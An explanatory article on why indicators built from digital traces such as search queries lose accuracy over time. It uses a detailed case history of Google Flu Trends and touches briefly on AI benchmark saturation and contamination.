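# Why digital-trace indicators decay and what that means for tracking AI progress

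## What a digital-trace indicator is and what it means for one to decay

A digital trace is a record that people or software leave as a by-product of using an online system, such as a search query, a job advert, a code commit or a page view. An indicator is a number that someone computes from such traces, or from a test, and treats as a sign of something else, called its target. Traces are attractive because they arrive quickly and cost little, while a survey or an official statistic on the same subject may take months. Epidemiologists, economists and people who follow the progress of artificial intelligence have all built indicators from them. Many such indicators work at first and then lose accuracy. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from search queries, is a well-known example.

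Suppose a city's health office wants to know how many residents have hay fever this week. This number is the target. A search company gives the office a weekly count of searches for "hay fever", which is the indicator. The office also runs a household survey, whose results arrive six weeks late. The survey is the reference measure: it is slower and more expensive than the indicator, but trusted enough to check the indicator against. Comparing last year's counts with last year's surveys, the office finds about one counted search for every ten people with hay fever. Fitting this numerical relation is calibration, and fitting it again on newer data is recalibration. This week's count is 10,000, so the office multiplies by ten and announces an estimate of 100,000 people with hay fever. An estimate of the present made before the official figure is out is called a nowcast.

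The weak point is the "one for every ten" ratio, because nobody designed the searches to measure hay fever. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of errors in research on digital traces, contrasts this with a survey, where the researcher writes the question and chooses whom to ask. A researcher using traces has to work with what users happened to do and what the platform happened to store. If either changes, the old calibration no longer fits. Decay is the loss of accuracy over time caused by changes in the relation between indicator and target.

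### What goes into a count

It helps to write the count as a product:

count = target level × share of people using the system × acts per person × share of acts recorded

Each factor applies to the result of the one before it. In the example, the second factor is the share of hay fever sufferers who use this search engine, the third is the number of searches each of them makes in a week, and the fourth is the share of those searches that appears in the published count. Suppose the amount of hay fever stays flat while use of the search engine rises by 10% and the company records 20% more of the searches.

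| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with hay fever | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Share using the search engine | 0.50 | 0.55 | +10% |
| Searches per user | 2 | 2 | none |
| Share of searches recorded | 0.10 | 0.12 | +20% |
| Count | 10,000 | 13,200 | +32% |

The two increases multiply (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32), so the indicator rises by 32% even though nobody new has fallen ill. The office still multiplies by ten, so it reports 132,000 sufferers.

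Calibration gives only the product of the last three factors, here 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, not their individual values. A later count doesn't separate the factors either. A 32% rise in hay fever with everything else constant would have produced the same 13,200. Changes can also cancel, so an indicator can stay steady while its target changes. If hay fever rose by a quarter while searches per user fell by a fifth, the count would stay the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

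Wildlife biologists use the same equation. They often count the animals seen along a route and treat the count as an index of how many there are. In *Large scale wildlife monitoring studies*, Pollock, Nichols and colleagues (2002) explain that this assumes the count is proportional to population density, that the constant of proportionality is the probability of detecting an animal, and that this probability stays the same across places and years. They add that the assumption is clearly invalid in many field studies, and they propose counting at many points and estimating the detection probability at a smaller sub-sample of them. In *Estimating the number of animals in wildlife populations*, Lancia, Kendall and colleagues (2005) caution against using an index at all unless someone can verify the assumption for the comparison at hand. The health office could similarly ask a few hundred sufferers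 each season whether they searched, where, and how often. That would cover two of the three factors, but the office would depend on the search company for the share recorded.

The product leaves out traces that have nothing to do with the target. Bots and students writing essays also search for "hay fever". Sen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who collects searches containing "Trump" to study interest in the president and also picks up people asking about "playing a trump card". Strictly, the count is the product plus these unrelated traces, which can increase or decrease even when the product stays the same.

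### Three kinds of drift

In *Drifting*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik sorts the changes that spoil long-run comparisons into three kinds. Population drift is a change in who uses the system, behavioural drift is a change in how people use it, and system drift is a change in the system itself. The classification rests on a rule from another sociologist, Otis Dudley Duncan: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure". An analyst of digital traces usually can't follow this rule, because a company owns the measure and changes it for its own reasons.

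Population drift mainly changes the second factor, the share of people using the system. It can be slow, like the rise in the average age of social media users since 2008, or very fast. During the 2012 US presidential election, the proportion of political tweets written by women varied from day to day, so an apparent swing in mood on Twitter might only have been a change in who was tweeting. Population drift can also change the third factor, acts per person. If new users search half as often as existing users, the average falls even if no individual changes their habits.

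Behavioural drift changes the number of acts per person. Salganik's example comes from Zeynep Tufekci, who followed the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul both on Twitter and on the ground. Once the protests became the dominant story, many people stopped adding the protest hashtags to their tweets, because everyone already knew the topic and hashtags used up scarce characters. The hashtag count fell even as the protests intensified. Someone with only the count would have concluded that discussion had died down well before it did.

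System drift is the least tidy of the three. In the simplest case it changes only the share of acts recorded, but a redesign can also change what people do. Facebook raised the length limit on status updates, so a study of how updates changed over the years would partly measure the effect of the higher limit. Sen and colleagues mention Facebook's friend suggestions, which affect the friendships users form, and "trending" lists, which shift users' attention. Salganik calls this algorithmic confounding and, in *Algorithmically confounded*, warns that it is particularly hard to deal with because the relevant features are often proprietary, poorly documented and constantly changing.

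Wikipedia's page views are a recent example of how ordinary this decay is. In 2025, human page views seemed to be holding up, until a spike in traffic from Brazil turned out to come from bots built to look like people. As Computing reported in *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation revised its detection rules and found that human views between March and August were about 8% lower than a year earlier, a decline that bot traffic had hidden.

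The other episode began when Google started placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares search traffic across language versions of the same Wikipedia articles to see whether the summaries replace visits. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that the estimated loss is about 5% of search referrals, and that Google disputes the metric. If the estimate is right, anyone who uses Wikipedia views to measure public interest will see a drop that only reflects people reading Google's summaries instead of the articles.

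### Correlation, level and error

Saying that an indicator has lost accuracy requires a measure of accuracy. The correlation coefficient, r, is the most popular choice but a poor one. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two series follow a straight-line relation, but any rising straight line gives a correlation of 1, whatever its slope. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, illustrate this with the calipers that doctors use to measure fat under the skin. The calipers pinch a fold and so measure two thicknesses of fat, and halving the reading gives one. The full and halved readings have a correlation of exactly 1, even though one set is twice the other.

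Drift often distorts an indicator's levels while preserving the pattern of rises and falls. Suppose the true number of sufferers over four weeks is 100, 200, 300 and 200 thousand, and the indicator, inflated by 32%, gives 132, 264, 396 and 264 thousand. The correlation is 1 and the indicator shows the correct shape of the season, even though every level is too high.

Mean absolute error catches this. Take the difference between estimate and reference measure in each period, drop the minus signs, and average:

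mean absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

where each e is one period's estimate minus its reference value. The result is in the units of the target. For the inflated indicator the errors are 32, 64, 96 and 64, which average 64 thousand people. A rival that gave 110, 190, 310 and 190 would have a slightly lower correlation, 0.99, and a mean absolute error of only 10.

Dropping the minus signs before averaging the differences keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling. Bland and Altman compared two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94, and because of cancellation the average difference was only 2.1 litres per minute. But they calculated that for an individual patient the small meter might read 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, which they judged unacceptable for clinical use.

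An indicator can decay and still be useful. The usual test is to compare it with a naive baseline, a simple forecast such as repeating the last known figure. If the true number were available every week, repeating the previous week's number would miss by 100 thousand in each of the last three weeks of the example, while the inflated indicator misses by about 75 thousand on average. But the health office waits six weeks for its survey, so its baseline would use older figures.

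### What decay is not

Some indicators never worked. In *Social Data*, a review of the pitfalls in this kind of research, Olteanu and colleagues (2019) distinguish construct validity, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture, from temporal validity, whether a finding still holds as things change. Only a loss of temporal validity is decay. Sen and colleagues discuss studies that treat positive tweets about a US president as approval. The standard survey question asks how the president is handling the job, whereas a friendly tweet may be about the president's private life. If the tweets and the survey question never measured the same thing, recalibration has no good earlier relation to restore. However, an invalid indicator can fit past data by luck, and its first failure on new data then looks just like decay.

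Random noise is another source of confusion. *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022) documents a case that shows both noise and drift. Google Health Trends, a data service for researchers, computes search frequencies from a random sample of searches that Google refreshes daily, so two requests for the same past week give slightly different results. In June 2022 Myburgh extracted weekly figures for 421 search topics in 30 countries, going back to January 2019. In July Google changed its sampling method for all data from 1 January 2022 onward, and Myburgh extracted the same weeks again. The past searches themselves could not have changed between the two extractions. For each year from 2019 to 2021, the median correlation between the extractions was about 0.96, which reflects ordinary noise. For 2022 it was 0.262, and the new values were mostly higher.

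The fall in correlation probably overstates the damage somewhat. The 2022 data cover only 21 weeks, and correlation tends to be lower when values span a narrower range, as Bland and Altman also note. But in a separate check, Myburgh found that 79% of the unusually large differences between the extractions fell in those 21 weeks, which make up about 12% of the period. The disagreement began on the date of a known change and ran mostly in one direction, whereas noise would be scattered over the whole series.

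A surprising movement in the indicator may also reflect a real change. A sudden drop in hay fever searches, for example, may be due to a wet spring. The count alone can't show whether the change is real, so an analyst who "corrects" every surprising movement will eventually erase a real one. Telling the difference requires evidence from outside the trace, either from the reference measure when it arrives or from an observer on the ground, as Tufekci was in Istanbul.

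### Goodhart's law, and tests that someone designed

None of the drifts described so far requires anyone to care about the indicator. Matters get worse when people do. In the early 1970s central banks began steering by the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of it that had shown the most stable relation to national income and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the very measures the banks had picked. The economist Charles Goodhart, in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), recalls that this prompted the remark now known by that name. Goodhart's law holds that any statistical regularity so far observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". (A popular later version speaks of a measure becoming a "target", meaning a goal to hit and not, as here,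 the thing to be measured.)

Goodhart describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation, so it is better taken as a warning than as a theorem. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the line covers several distinct failures. The most familiar one affects acts per person in the product formula. If the city sent free allergy medicine to the districts with the most searches, residents would have a reason to search more, ill or not, and acts per person would rise.

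The law applies especially strongly to AI benchmarks, although they are not digital traces. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that an evaluator gives to AI models and scores. The evaluator chooses the questions, decides which models take the test and records every answer, and so largely controls the factors that drift in a trace count. Even with this control, the meaning of a score can still change over time.

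Evaluators can unintentionally change what a test measures when they revise it. In 1986 the US national reading assessment showed large, unexplained declines among 9- and 17-year-olds. Officials withheld the results and tested again in 1988. According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the follow-up report concluded that the declines probably occurred because assessors had asked the 1984 questions in a different context, though the results were still "not fully understood".

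A test can also lose its meaning while staying word for word the same. Smith (2005), in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, adds a second rule to Duncan's, which is to change a constant measure when it stops measuring the same thing. In 1937 Gallup asked Americans whether they preferred to get national news from a newspaper or the radio. Repeating the question in the 1950s would have missed television. Some survey questions on racial integration stopped distinguishing between respondents because support grew until nearly everyone gave the same answer. The same thing happens to benchmarks when scores cluster near the maximum, which is called saturation. Benchmark questions or answers may also end up in a model's training data (contamination), so that a high score partly reflects memory, and developers who want a good score may train for the test. Smith's remedy for ageing survey questions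 was to ask the old and new ones side by side for a time and calibrate one against the other before dropping the old.

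## How Google Flu Trends was built and where it went wrong

Google Flu Trends published estimates of US flu levels from November 2008 to August 2015. Its record is unusually easy for outsiders to check because, during each flu season, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, published the figure that Google had estimated a week or two earlier.

### From 50 million queries to 45

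Doctors in a network of clinics reported to the CDC each week how many patients had an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC published this as a percentage of all visits for each of nine regions of the country. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009), which had a co-author from the CDC, describes how a team at Google built an indicator to match this reference measure.

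The researchers used five years of search logs to count how often people made each of the 50 million most common US queries, by week and state. A query was an exact string of words, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" were counted separately. They then divided each count by the total number of Google searches in that state that week. This keeps general growth in the use of Google from looking like an epidemic, but it doesn't correct for changes in the mix of users or searches.

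The model relates two shares. P is the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that are flu-related:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

The logit, or log-odds, of a share p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Using it prevents the model from ever estimating a percentage below 0 or above 100. Calibration supplies the two constants β₀ and β₁, and ε is the error. When p is small, p / (1 − p) is almost the same as p, so for flu the formula comes close to

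P ≈ e^β₀ × Q^β₁

If β₁ were exactly 1, this would be the rule of the hay fever office, which multiplied its searches by a fixed number.

The formula doesn't specify which queries count as flu-related, so the engineers chose them by how well they predicted the CDC data. They tested each of the 50 million queries alone as Q in each of the nine regions, for a total of 450 million models. Every region had 128 weeks of CDC data, from September 2003 to March 2007. The engineers fitted each model to 96 of those weeks and measured its correlation with the CDC figures in the other 32, doing this four times so that every week was held out once. This produced 36 correlations for each query, four per region, and the engineers ranked the queries by their average correlation (after a standard transformation).

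Next they tried adding up different numbers of the top-ranked queries and found that the top 45 best matched held-out weeks. All 45 concerned flu or something close to it, such as remedies, symptoms and complications like pneumonia. Nineteen of the next 55 queries had nothing to do with flu, and these made up more than half of that group's search volume. Their topics included high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season, and the 81st query was "oscar nominations". The ranking could not separate searches that follow flu from searches that follow winter, so some of the flu-related queries in the top 45 may also have ranked highly partly because of the season.

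Finally, the engineers fitted one model, with a single pair of constants, to 128 data points from each of the nine regions, or 1,152 in total.

### What the validation tested

The 1,152 data points cover only four winters, and they are far from independent, because one week's flu level resembles the last and all the regions have their flu season at about the same time of year. The engineers tested 50 million candidate queries against them, more than 43,000 for every data point, so some queries were bound to fit well by luck. Anyone judging a new indicator should count the separate episodes in the calibration data, here four, and ask how many candidates the builders tried.

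The CDC also published no regional figures outside the flu season, so the engineers had no summer data to fit the model to. The model still produced summer estimates, which nobody could check.

Ginsberg and colleagues held back 42 weeks of data, from March 2007 to May 2008, and used them only for a final test. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures, higher than the 0.90 in the fitting data. But the 42 weeks contained only one flu season, and it was an ordinary one. The result is therefore good evidence that the model would work in a winter like the previous four, and hardly any evidence about other conditions.

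The builders warned that worried but healthy people might search more in a pandemic and inflate the estimates, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alarm. The first serious error was instead an underestimate.

The reference measure, the CDC's figures on doctor visits, was also open to question, because many people with a fever and a cough don't have flu. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, compared Flu Trends with the share of laboratory tests that were positive for the influenza virus. Over the five seasons to spring 2008, Flu Trends had a correlation of 0.94 with the doctor-visit figures but only 0.72 with the laboratory results, compared with 0.85 between the doctor-visit figures and the laboratory results. A hospital planning for fevers and coughs could reasonably rely on the 0.94, but anyone tracking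 the virus needed the 0.72, which the published validation didn't include.

### The missed wave of 2009

In the spring of 2009, a new flu strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States. The wave ran through months for which the CDC had normally published no data that the model could be fitted to. From May to August, Flu Trends' national estimates stayed below the level expected without an epidemic.

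Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) give the fullest account in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Some of them worked at New York City's health department, which had its own count of emergency-room visits for comparison. They checked Flu Trends for the whole country, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City, using every week from June 2003 to March 2013. To measure the size of an epidemic, they estimated the level expected without flu in each series and added up the weekly excess above it.

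In the spring wave, the national excess was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC data and 0.3 in Flu Trends, a ratio of 0.03. New York was hit harder than in any other epidemic of that decade. In the worst week, 14.3% of the city's emergency visits were for influenza-like illness, but the highest Flu Trends estimate was 1.4%.

Yet the national R² for the same wave was 0.91. R², the square of the correlation coefficient, is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Flu Trends rose and fell at the right times, but it barely moved. In New York, the estimate rose by about a twentieth of a percentage point for each additional point of real illness.

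Google's own evaluation, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), reports a much lower correlation for the first wave. Its r of 0.29 gives an R² of about 0.08, compared with 0.91 in the other study of the same model in the same months. Cook and colleagues started their window four weeks earlier and left out two weeks around the beginning of May because media attention was so intense. The national CDC figure peaked in one of those two weeks, which probably explains much of the gap, since a correlation over some sixteen weeks can depend heavily on a single high point. An evaluation should therefore list the weeks it excludes and give the result with and without them. Excluding the weeks of greatest public alarm is a particular problem because officials most need the estimate then.

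Cook and colleagues also give the root mean square error, which is like the mean absolute error except that it squares the errors before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so that large misses count for more. Here are their figures for the original model:

| Period | Correlation with CDC data | Root mean square error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 to March 2009 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
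| First pandemic wave, to early August 2009 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Second pandemic wave, to December 2009 | 0.92 | 2.3 |

The old model's correlation recovered in the autumn, but its error was by far the largest of any period. The error grew partly because there was much more flu to estimate, but the estimates were also consistently too low. Cook and colleagues concluded that both the old model and its replacement had performed well before and during the pandemic. Olson and colleagues reject that conclusion because it relies on correlation.

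### A new model and a rewritten past

Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The engineers used the same basic method but allowed less common queries and added the first months of the pandemic to the training data. The new model had about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one. Searches about flu complications and their symptoms fell from 48% of the model's search volume to 17%, while searches about ordinary flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%.

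The two models fit the years before the pandemic almost equally well, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94, although they relied on largely different searches. Nobody could therefore tell from that fit which searches to trust, and the two sets diverged as soon as conditions changed. Anyone building an indicator can look for this problem in advance by fitting several versions with different inputs and checking how far apart their estimates drift on new data.

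Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.945 for the new model during the first pandemic wave, against 0.29 for the old one. But the engineers had trained the new model on data from that wave, so its figure measures fit to training data, while the old model's measures live performance. Comparing the two makes the improvement look far better established than it was. The second wave is a fairer test, and the new model's correlation there was 0.985, though the first six weeks of that period were also training data.

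According to Olson and colleagues, Google also replaced its published estimates for past years with the new model's estimates in September 2009. The new series put the national excess for the spring wave at 94% of the CDC's figure, while the live estimates had captured only 3%. Someone who downloaded the data in 2010 would have seen a curve that tracked the pandemic well. To see the failure, they would have needed the series as it stood in the summer of 2009. Statisticians call the version of a series from a given date a vintage.

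Google's archive of past estimates later became unreliable. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years actually contained the 2008 model's estimates. They could confirm the mix-up only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of the website. Anyone who relies on an indicator should save each estimate on the day it comes out, because a provider's chart of past performance may include estimates made with hindsight.

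### Fitted and live accuracy

Olson and colleagues separate the weeks the engineers used to build each model from the weeks that followed. The table gives R² against the surveillance data for both periods.

| | Original model, fitted | Original model, live | 2009 model, fitted | 2009 model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
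| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Nationally, each model lost between 0.2 and 0.3 when it was applied beyond the data it was built on. If anything, this understates the original model's decline, because its "live" period starts in March 2007 and so includes the validation season, when the model did well but wasn't yet public.

New York's R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03 because the ratio of searches to illness changed, although searches still followed illness within each period. The city's R² was 0.78 within the spring wave alone and 0.87 over the seasons before the pandemic. But the two periods followed different lines, one fairly steep and one nearly flat, and no single line fits both. (Olson and colleagues compared statewide estimates with city visits here, but the same mismatch was present in the fitting period and caused no visible problem.)

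R² can also rise in live use, as the 2009 model's did in New York, from 0.51 to 0.77. This doesn't mean the estimates were accurate, because the live period includes a winter in which the model estimated almost three times the city's true excess.

When a new indicator is reported with an R² of 0.9, a reader should first check whether the figure comes from fitted or live weeks. A figure from fitted weeks shows only that the indicator describes the past, which almost anyone can achieve with enough candidate predictors. Flu Trends doesn't provide a standard discount for such figures, because the change in live weeks ranged from a near-total loss of fit to a gain, depending on the place and the model. It does suggest that national accuracy is a poor guide to local accuracy, and that a live record of only ordinary seasons doesn't show how the indicator will perform in an unusual one.

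### The overshoot of 2012–13

For three years the 2009 model seemed to work well. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google, reports a mean absolute error of 0.30 percentage points from launch until the 2012–13 season, and a largest weekly error of 1.13 points. In the fairly severe winter that followed, Flu Trends estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits in the week beginning 13 January 2013 were for influenza-like illness, more than twice the CDC's figure of 4.52%.

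Over the whole season, Olson and colleagues found, the estimated national excess was 2.68 times the surveillance figure. The national R² was 0.90. These two numbers, together with those from 2009, make the case against relying on correlation about as plainly as real data can:

| National epidemic | R² | Estimated excess ÷ CDC excess |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009, 2009 model | 0.98 | 0.74 |
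| Winter 2012–13, 2009 model | 0.90 | 2.68 |

An official who saw only the middle column would have thought the three performances much alike.

Copeland and colleagues say they mainly wanted to get the start and peak of each season right, and that the size of an epidemic was generally a secondary concern. That is a reasonable aim, since vaccine planning depends on timing. But Olson and colleagues estimate that Flu Trends put the start of the 2012–13 season eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late. It had also been eight weeks early the year before.

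Flu Trends was already overestimating flu before that winter. In the first week of 2012, it gave a figure of 2.86%, while the CDC's was 1.74%. Google's engineers treat this 1.13-point error as minor, but Lazer and colleagues point out that the estimate was about 65% too high. The error looked small in percentage points because there was so little flu at the time. Lazer and colleagues also found that Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013.

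A sound indicator should be too high about as often as it is too low. Google Flu Trends was too high in all but eight of 108 weeks. One week's error tends to resemble the last, so these weeks aren't 108 separate pieces of evidence, but such a lopsided count is still hard to put down to chance. Anyone can keep this count on paper. Even if all eight exceptions fell in the first 52 weeks, the estimates for the other 44 were too high, so the pattern was visible months before the overshoot made headlines.

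### Worse than last week's figure

Flu Trends had an average error of 0.30 points in these years, and even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu. The old data did well because flu levels change slowly from week to week.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) makes the comparison over the longest period, March 2007 to August 2015, using each week's estimate from the Flu Trends model in use at the time. The baseline, which repeats the CDC's figure for the previous week, had a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends. The Flu Trends error was still 0.38 when the period before the 2009 rebuild was excluded.

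This baseline may have an unfair advantage because the CDC revises its figures as late reports arrive, and nobody could have used the final versions at the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the CDC's first releases where these survive. The baseline's error rose to 0.27 and that of Flu Trends to 0.42, so the gap narrowed but the baseline was still more accurate. Forecasting no flu every week would have given an error of 1.94 points. The searches clearly carried a good deal of information about flu, but on their own they carried less than a figure the CDC already published for free. An indicator that is less accurate than the official figure can still be worth combining with it.

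This test takes almost no effort, and the builders of an indicator should run it before launch. If the indicator can't beat the last official figure, it has to offer some other advantage, such as covering places or periods with no official figure, where its accuracy is hard to check.

### The revisions of 2013 and 2014

Google blamed the overshoot on heavy news coverage that led healthy people to search, though others dispute this. Its engineers also admitted that they had let the model become outdated. Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that Google would update the model every year, but Copeland and colleagues report that it made no such updates after 2009 because the model seemed to be doing well. But Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, writes that Google retrained the original model once a year. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility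 of Google Flu Trends*, list only three revisions in total, in 2009, August 2013 and August 2014. If they are right, Google used one calibration for almost four years. Katsikopoulos and colleagues observe that each of the first two versions did worse the longer it had been in use.

Copeland and colleagues tested whether regular retraining would have prevented the overshoot. For the week in January 2013 when the CDC reported 4.52%, the old method retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 gave 8.21% instead of 10.56%, which removed about two-fifths of the error. A different method, Elastic Net, gave 5.82%. It gives each query its own weight, whereas the old method added the queries together. The form of the model mattered more than newer data, but every version they tried was still too high that week.

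It isn't clear which of these changes reached the public. Copeland and colleagues announced Elastic Net and a way of damping spikes caused by news coverage. A year later, Stefansen described the model for 2013–14 as retrained but "still using the original method". According to eWeek, Google applied the revision to estimates from 1 August 2013 onward. Outsiders couldn't check by examining the model, because Google kept the list of queries secret. Google had reason to do so, since searches for one of the queries jumped at once when a newspaper printed it in 2008.

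The revised model did better, but Lazer and colleagues found its estimates too high in 23 of its first 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. Its mean absolute error was 0.21 points, compared with 0.23 for a forecast made from older CDC figures and the time of year. That difference could easily be due to chance. One season is too short to show which of two such similar methods is more accurate, so a single good year is weak evidence that a repaired indicator is fixed.

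For the 2014–15 season, Google redesigned the model to take in CDC data as the season went on. Earlier versions had used CDC data only for training. Kandula and Shaman averaged the squared errors over the country and its ten health regions and got 0.29 for 2013–14 and 0.34 for 2014–15. Both figures are far below the 5.85 for 2012–13 and close to those for the ordinary seasons before it. They judged that the final model was not markedly better than its predecessors.

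It ran for only one season before Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google offered the search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC so that they could build their own models. The company denied having lost confidence in the data's accuracy, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*. It left the past estimates online, and Kandula and Shaman used them years later, as did Katsikopoulos and colleagues.

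## Finding out why an indicator has lost accuracy

Google's engineers blamed the 2012–13 overshoot on news coverage, whereas Lazer and colleagues suspected changes to the search engine. The right fix depends on the cause. If healthy people searched because of a scare, the old calibration should work again once the scare is over, and an analyst who recalibrates to the scare will make next year's estimates too low. If the search engine now prompts more flu searches, the estimates will stay too high until someone recalibrates.

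### The shape of the error

An indicator's error can grow because the indicator changed or because the reference measure did, so the first check is on the reference measure. The CDC's figure depends on how much flu there is and on how readily sick people go to the doctor. Cook and colleagues mention evidence that people went more readily for mild illness in the first pandemic wave of 2009. They put the share of visits for flu-like illness that the CDC's network captured at 61% in that wave and 43% in the next. If this inflated the CDC's figure by the ratio of those percentages, about 1.4, Flu Trends would have looked too low by the same factor. It was too low by a factor of more than 30, so the reference measure explains very little of the error.

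The next step is to divide each estimate by its reference value rather than subtract one from the other. A count is a product of several factors, so a lasting change in one factor multiplies the estimate by roughly the same amount whether there is much flu or little. The difference in percentage points grows and shrinks with the flu, which can make a lasting error look like a sudden breakdown. Between the first week of 2012 and mid-January 2013, Flu Trends went from 1.1 to 6.0 points too high, but the ratio of its estimate to the CDC figure rose only from 1.64 to 2.34. Any explanation of the 2013 overshoot therefore has to account for a factor of about 1.6 that was already present a year earlier and a further factor of about 1.4.

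Plotting this ratio over time narrows the list of possible causes. A spike that lasts a few weeks suggests news or manipulation, and a lasting jump that begins on one date suggests a change to the system. Changes in people's habits tend to produce a gradual slope. If the ratio swings with the time of year, the indicator may be following the season instead of the target.

Control series, which are traces from the same system that should not respond to the target, also help. Delphi Epidata's *Google Symptoms*, the documentation of a dataset from a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes six sets of searches for respiratory symptoms, one for eye symptoms, and a control set that includes type 2 diabetes, hair loss and weight gain. Between 13 May and 6 August 2024, the values in every set fell to between half and three-quarters of their earlier level. The fall in the control set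 pointed to a problem with the data source, because a lull in respiratory illness should not reduce searches for hair loss. Without the control set, the fall in cough searches could have been mistaken for the end of a wave of illness. An outage in Google's data pipeline had caused the fall, and the lost data could not be recovered.

### Chance matches and the winter detector

Google's method of ranking queries did not separate searches related to flu from searches that were simply more common in winter. Lazer and colleagues called the original Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector". *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation* (Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as a general weakness of choosing queries by correlation.

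A flu indicator that tracks winter rather than flu works in ordinary winters but fails the first time flu arrives at another time of year. It should fail in every region, even if the search engine hasn't changed. Testing on the held-out season that reassured Cook and colleagues couldn't reveal this flaw, because that season was also a winter.

A better test removes the season first. For each week, the analyst subtracts the average for that week of the year from both the searches and the flu figures, then correlates what is left. In a January when flu is unusually bad, searches that follow flu should be unusually high, while searches that only follow winter should be about normal. Four winters of data contain few independent deviations, so a pass is weak evidence, though a clear failure is informative. The analyst can also run the whole selection procedure on a target with the same season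 but no connection to flu, such as sales of snow shovels. If the queries chosen for shovel sales fit them as well as the original queries fit flu, the fit to flu is little evidence of a real connection. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) cites earlier work in which stricter time-series methods eliminated a substantial fraction of the symptom terms that simple correlation had picked out.

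The evidence from 2009 only partly fits the explanation that the model was a winter detector. Cook and colleagues built separate estimates from single queries in the original model. Before the pandemic, the estimates from "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all closely followed the CDC data. During the pandemic, the estimates from "symptoms of flu" still did, but those from the other two queries were clearly too low. Searches for complications such as pneumonia had made up 42% of the model's search volume.

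Searches for pneumonia, unlike those for basketball, are connected to flu because flu can cause pneumonia. But other winter infections cause it too, so those searches had probably been rising and falling with these infections as well as with flu.

A rival explanation is that people with the new strain searched less for complications whatever the time of year. The autumn wave doesn't show which explanation is right, because it peaked in October, also well outside the usual flu season. An ordinary winter would have been a better test, since a winter detector should have recovered then. But Google had replaced the model by that time, and Cook and colleagues' comparison ends in December 2009.

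### A burst of news coverage

If news coverage is driving searches, they should rise within days, in places with and without illness, and the excess should fade as coverage does. Searches for the epidemic's name should also rise more than searches for "fever", because people who have read about an epidemic tend to look up its name, whereas fever is a term people have reason to look up when they have one.

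Something like this happened in the spring of 2009, when names for the disease, such as "influenza a", rose from 3% to 11% of the search volume in Google's second model, according to Cook and colleagues, and specific symptoms such as "fever" fell from 39% to 28%. The model's total still stayed close to the CDC data, though the engineers had used data from those same months to build it. Neither model included the popular search "swine flu", because it had not followed flu in earlier seasons. Choosing queries by their long-run record therefore gives some protection against the effects of news, at least when the news introduces new words.

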